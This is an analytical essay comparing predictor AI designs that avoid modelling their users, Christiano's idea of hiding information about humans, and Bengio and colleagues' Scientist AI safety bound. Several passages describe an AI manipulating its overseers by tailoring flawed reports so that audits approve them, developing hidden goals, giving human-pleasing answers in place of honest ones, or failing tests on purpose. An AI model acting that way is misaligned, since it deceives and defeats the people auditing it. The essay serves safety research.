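A manufacturer that asks other firms which plug they expect to win is collecting evidence about people, and a predictor that uses this evidence well has a model of them. Most useful questions seem to need a model of third parties, but the user's own decision can often remain an input. This suggests a compromise called the *partial design*, in which the predictor models third parties but not the user, whose decision it receives as an input.

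For the pricing firm, the builders would train the predictor on sales records, market data and the rival's past prices. They would leave out the firm's emails, meeting minutes and any record of which forecasts its managers liked. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant recommend modelling people either very well or not at all. The partial design does neither, so it may keep some of the safety benefits of avoiding human models and lose others.

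### Why it may be enough to leave out the reader

The worries about manipulation and weak audits concern the people who read and judge the answers. To mislead the firm's managers, a faulty predictor needs information about which errors they would overlook, which a model of the rival's pricing team doesn't directly provide. The rival's team also doesn't check the forecasts, so modelling it doesn't make the managers' audit less independent.

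Suppose half of a system's reports are sound, and the managers approve 90 per cent of those. If the system knows nothing about the managers, they might also approve 20 per cent of the flawed reports. An approved report then has an 82 per cent chance of being sound. If the system can tailor its reports so well that the managers approve 80 per cent of the flawed ones, that chance falls to 53 per cent, and approval is almost no evidence that a report is sound. The partial design preserves the audit to the extent that it keeps the approval rate for flawed reports close to 20 per cent.

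Safety also depends on the form of the answer. A forecast that the firm will sell 7,400 units next month leaves little room for a persuasive argument, and the firm will soon find out whether it was right. A 40-page strategy report can contain many persuasive arguments, and nobody can check what it says about the options the firm rejects.

The predictor only answers questions, so its models of third parties can affect them only through what the user does or publishes. However, if the user publishes the forecasts, third parties read them too. A central bank's predictor would have detailed models of the traders and households who read its forecasts, and not modelling the bank's staff would protect only the staff.

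Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about a reversed objective and threats apply to systems that try to satisfy human values. A predictor that works as intended has no such objective, so these worries give little reason to prefer the partial design to a predictor that models everyone.

### What a predictor of other people learns about the user

The firm's managers have a lot in common with everyone else. If the predictor learns that the rival's managers give too much weight to the first number they see, it has probably learned something about the firm's managers too. Leaving them out of the training data doesn't prevent a system from forecasting them, since Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants it had never seen. If general knowledge of people raised the share of flawed reports that pass from 20 to 50 per cent, an approved report would have a 64 per cent chance of being sound. That knowledge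 alone would do more than half of the damage to the audit that a full model of the managers would do.

Users also reveal their intentions through the questions they ask. A firm that asks about price increases of 5, 6 and 7 per cent but never about a cut has shown that it favours an increase. A predictor with no memory between questions would learn less this way, although a single long question can still reveal a lot. And when a rival has to guess the firm's decision, the predictor needs to model the rival's beliefs about the firm, which may be accurate.

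The partial design does almost nothing about simulated minds or unexpected agents, because both risks depend more on how detailed the models are than on whom they represent. A simulated rival that could suffer would matter as much as a simulated user, and the design leaves out only a few managers while still modelling every customer. A part of the predictor that acquired its own aims while working out the rival's plans could be as harmful as one that arose from modelling the user.

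### Whether overseers could tell the difference

In a public conversation in 2021, Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed whether to work on advanced AI that does little human modelling. Garrabrant's main reason for caution had changed since 2019, and he now stressed that overseers would struggle to tell acceptable human modelling from manipulation. He thought that after 20 years of serious effort they might be able to tell whether a system was modelling physics or people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it was modelling people for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them.

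If a system is supposed to have no human models, any sign of one is a reason to stop it. The partial design loses this simple check, because its overseers would expect nearly every answer to rely on models of people. They would have to distinguish a model of the rival's finance director from a model of the firm's own, and a network could well use the same internal machinery for both.

Shah agreed that some tasks bring a system closer to manipulation, but he saw human modelling as a matter of degree, depending mainly on the task. He favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. By that standard, forecasting how customers and a rival will respond to a price is one of the worse tasks.

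In the conversation, Garrabrant also raised a problem with oversight itself, which Shah put in general form and said he had not appreciated before. People can train a system on its results, such as whether a forecast came true, or on its process, meaning whether its reasoning looks sound. Results can be largely independent of the people who check them, but nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of people, so a system trained on its process also learns what its overseers find acceptable. Shah guessed that feedback on process might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a figure he admitted he had made up, but add only 1 per cent for a sales system, which already needs so much.

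For the partial design, even that 1 per cent could be serious, because it is about the people the design is meant to leave out. When the firm's managers mark the predictor's reasoning, they teach it what convinces them. The builders could avoid this by scoring the forecasts only against events, but then the predictor wouldn't be trained to reason in a way that people can follow. Garrabrant accepted that this creates its own safety risk, because a system that has to discover how to reason may develop methods that its builders don't understand. He considered the two risks different in kind and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah thought that a plan based on human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work than one that avoided human models.

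Shah also doubted that a system's lack of information about people would protect anyone if the system were far more capable than humans. If it had goals, it would have a reason to learn about people and might do so quickly. The partial design would protect people even less, because its predictor would already model people in general and would have to learn only about the user.

### Hiding information about people

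Someone could go further and actively hide the user from the predictor. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a version of this idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He was worried that a system trained to answer questions from examples labelled by people might learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows. The two give the same answer whenever the person is right. They differ if, for example, the system's sensor readings show that a machine is about to fail but an inspector would call it sound. If predicting the inspector is easier to learn, training may produce a system that also calls the machine sound.

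Christiano proposes telling the system little about people, or hiding some details of the training process. This makes people harder to predict, which strengthens the incentive to answer honestly. The proposal is hard to apply to the partial design, because its predictor needs a general model of people to forecast customers and could reuse that model to predict the inspector. The builders could hide only what distinguishes this inspector from other people.

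Christiano himself doubts the idea. He thinks a moderate leak of information might be harmless, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that. The labelled answers that the system must be trained on also show how people see the world, so it could work out the human view from them. His broader objection, which he applies to avoiding human models in general, is that this is "security through obscurity", because safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

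### Separating what people claim from what is true

Bengio and colleagues let their Scientist AI predictor model everyone, including the user, and seek safety by removing the predictor's stake in the outcome. They trace the danger to current training, which teaches language models to imitate human text, including text that expresses goals and deception, and later rewards them for pleasing the people who rate their outputs.

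To prevent imitation, they separate claims from facts before training. Direct measurements, proven statements and program outputs become factual records. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that somebody said something, with the source and the date. If the rival's director tells a newspaper that she will never cut prices, the data record that she said it. Whether she will cut prices remains a separate, unobserved statement. In training, the predictor must treat the truth of her claim as one possible explanation for her remark and assign it a probability that fits the rest of the evidence.

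The firm can then ask whether the rival will cut its price separately from asking what the director would say about it. This addresses the same problem as Christiano's proposal without hiding anything, because questions about what a person would say now have their own form.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that, outside mathematics and formal science, almost everything in the data would be a communication act. The predictor would have seen few plain facts about business or politics, so it might not learn what a factual question means there. They reply that one underlying fact often explains many separate reports, so representing the fact would help a system that looks for compact explanations. They say this premise needs testing. It is probably weakest for the questions that concern the firm most, such as what the rival's director intends. Nobody can observe her intentions directly,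 so the predictor can only infer a probability from what she says and does.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, a rule they call *consequence-invariance*. The rule also applies to how builders choose between predictors. Builders would break it if they trained ten versions, let the firm use each for a month and kept the one with the smallest errors, because a version whose forecasts fulfilled themselves would have an advantage. Training instead uses a dataset fixed in advance, and its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from combining initial assumptions with that data.

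They express the idea mathematically by imagining a swap between future events that were equally likely beforehand, with the past left unchanged. The swap should affect neither how training proceeds nor the ideal predictor.

In one example, a counter moves one step up or down each turn. The published probability of an upward step becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between a quarter and three-quarters. A predictor could steer the counter towards +5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever the counter was below +5 and a likely fall whenever it was above. Swapping up and down would turn this into a predictor that steers towards −5. A predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer towards either number, because any upward push at one position comes with an equal downward push at the mirror position.

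It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. In a real market, a rise and a fall in sales are seldom mirror images, so it is harder to say what the requirement rules out.

When an answer will affect events, the system tries to release a fixed point, such as the 50 per cent forecast for the charging plug. If several exist, as with the bank run, ordinary program code around the predictor selects one using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

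### The safety bound

Even training that doesn't favour any particular outcome could produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a *guardrail*. The designers specify a harmful event, and before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the odds of that event. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it fails if those estimates are wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it would raise the odds of the event beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place.

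Their main theorem says that at every step of training

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The definitions of R and C group all possible predictors into narrow bands by training error, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000.

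The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the main question is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

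The paper gives that number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence accounts for nearly all of the effect. Suppose a single mistaken belief, such as that people who joke are never in danger, caused all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 held that belief, the share would be one in 100. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the training error.

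The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training gives no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only if they happened to be linked to something it does reward, such as accuracy. Critics of such plans worry that a network may develop a goal that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with a hidden goal would still need to make the same coordinated errors, so it would be one of the rare dangerous predictors. The strength of this reply depends on the case for R and C being small.

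### What the argument leaves out

The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, and it measures safety against the posterior, which may itself be wrong about a danger. The pipeline for separating claims from facts has a set of requirements but no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the predictor might have internal beliefs that it cannot put into words, so its answers to questions might not reveal them.

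The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 1 per cent and the increases compounded, 500 answers would raise them about 145-fold. The theorem doesn't rule this out even for a perfectly honest predictor. Whoever deploys the system has to show separately that the total risk stays within the limit.

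Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, which is a problem for the partial design too. A firm could ask which false rumour about supplies would make its rival raise prices the most. Spreading a rumour is an action the firm strictly controls, so it is a valid input, and an accurate model of the rival would help the firm choose the rumour. The partial design, which protects the user from manipulation, makes it easier for the user to manipulate everyone else. A guardrail could block such questions, but only if the designers had counted deceiving a competitor as a harm.

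The guarantee also covers only a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several predictors interact, as they would if rival firms each bought one. Two counterfactual oracles can together produce a self-confirming forecast even when neither has an incentive to.

Competition could also undermine the rule against selecting predictors by their effects. Firms will tend to keep predictors whose advice made money and drop the rest. If developers then build on the ones firms keep, the consequences of past answers help determine which predictors exist, even if every training run follows the rule.

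### Tests that could prove each approach wrong

| Approach | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial design | Knowing people in general gives little power over particular readers | Managers approve far more of its flawed reports than of those from a system with no human models |
| Hiding the user | The predictor can't work out what the builders withheld | It predicts which flawed reports the managers will approve better than a stranger does |
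| Separating claims from facts | Factual questions keep their meaning in fields with few recorded facts | Its answers change when someone rephrases or translates the question, or follow popular opinion where that is known to be wrong |
| Scientist AI's safety bound | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error, and training does not favour them | Researchers find many dangerous predictors with similar training errors |

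A firm could run the tests in the first two rows with existing systems. It would need a set of reports with known flaws, and it would have to keep the managers' verdicts out of later training, since they would give the predictor the information it is meant to lack. A poor score at predicting the managers would be reassuring unless the system might have failed on purpose.

Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to test their plan. To test the safety bound, they would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. They say this search can refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare but can't establish it. Measuring R directly is even harder, because R depends on what randomly set networks with low training error are like, and such networks are very rare. They suggest using physicists' methods for estimating how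 often very rare states occur.

The two approaches are compatible. A Scientist AI predictor would already answer questions about interventions, so a firm could enter its price as an input and also keep its managers' emails out of the data. Leaving out the emails has little downside and might limit the damage if the argument about training is wrong. The omission would help least with questions such as whether a regulator will block a merger, because much of what the predictor had learned about how officials weigh evidence would also apply to the executives reading its answer.
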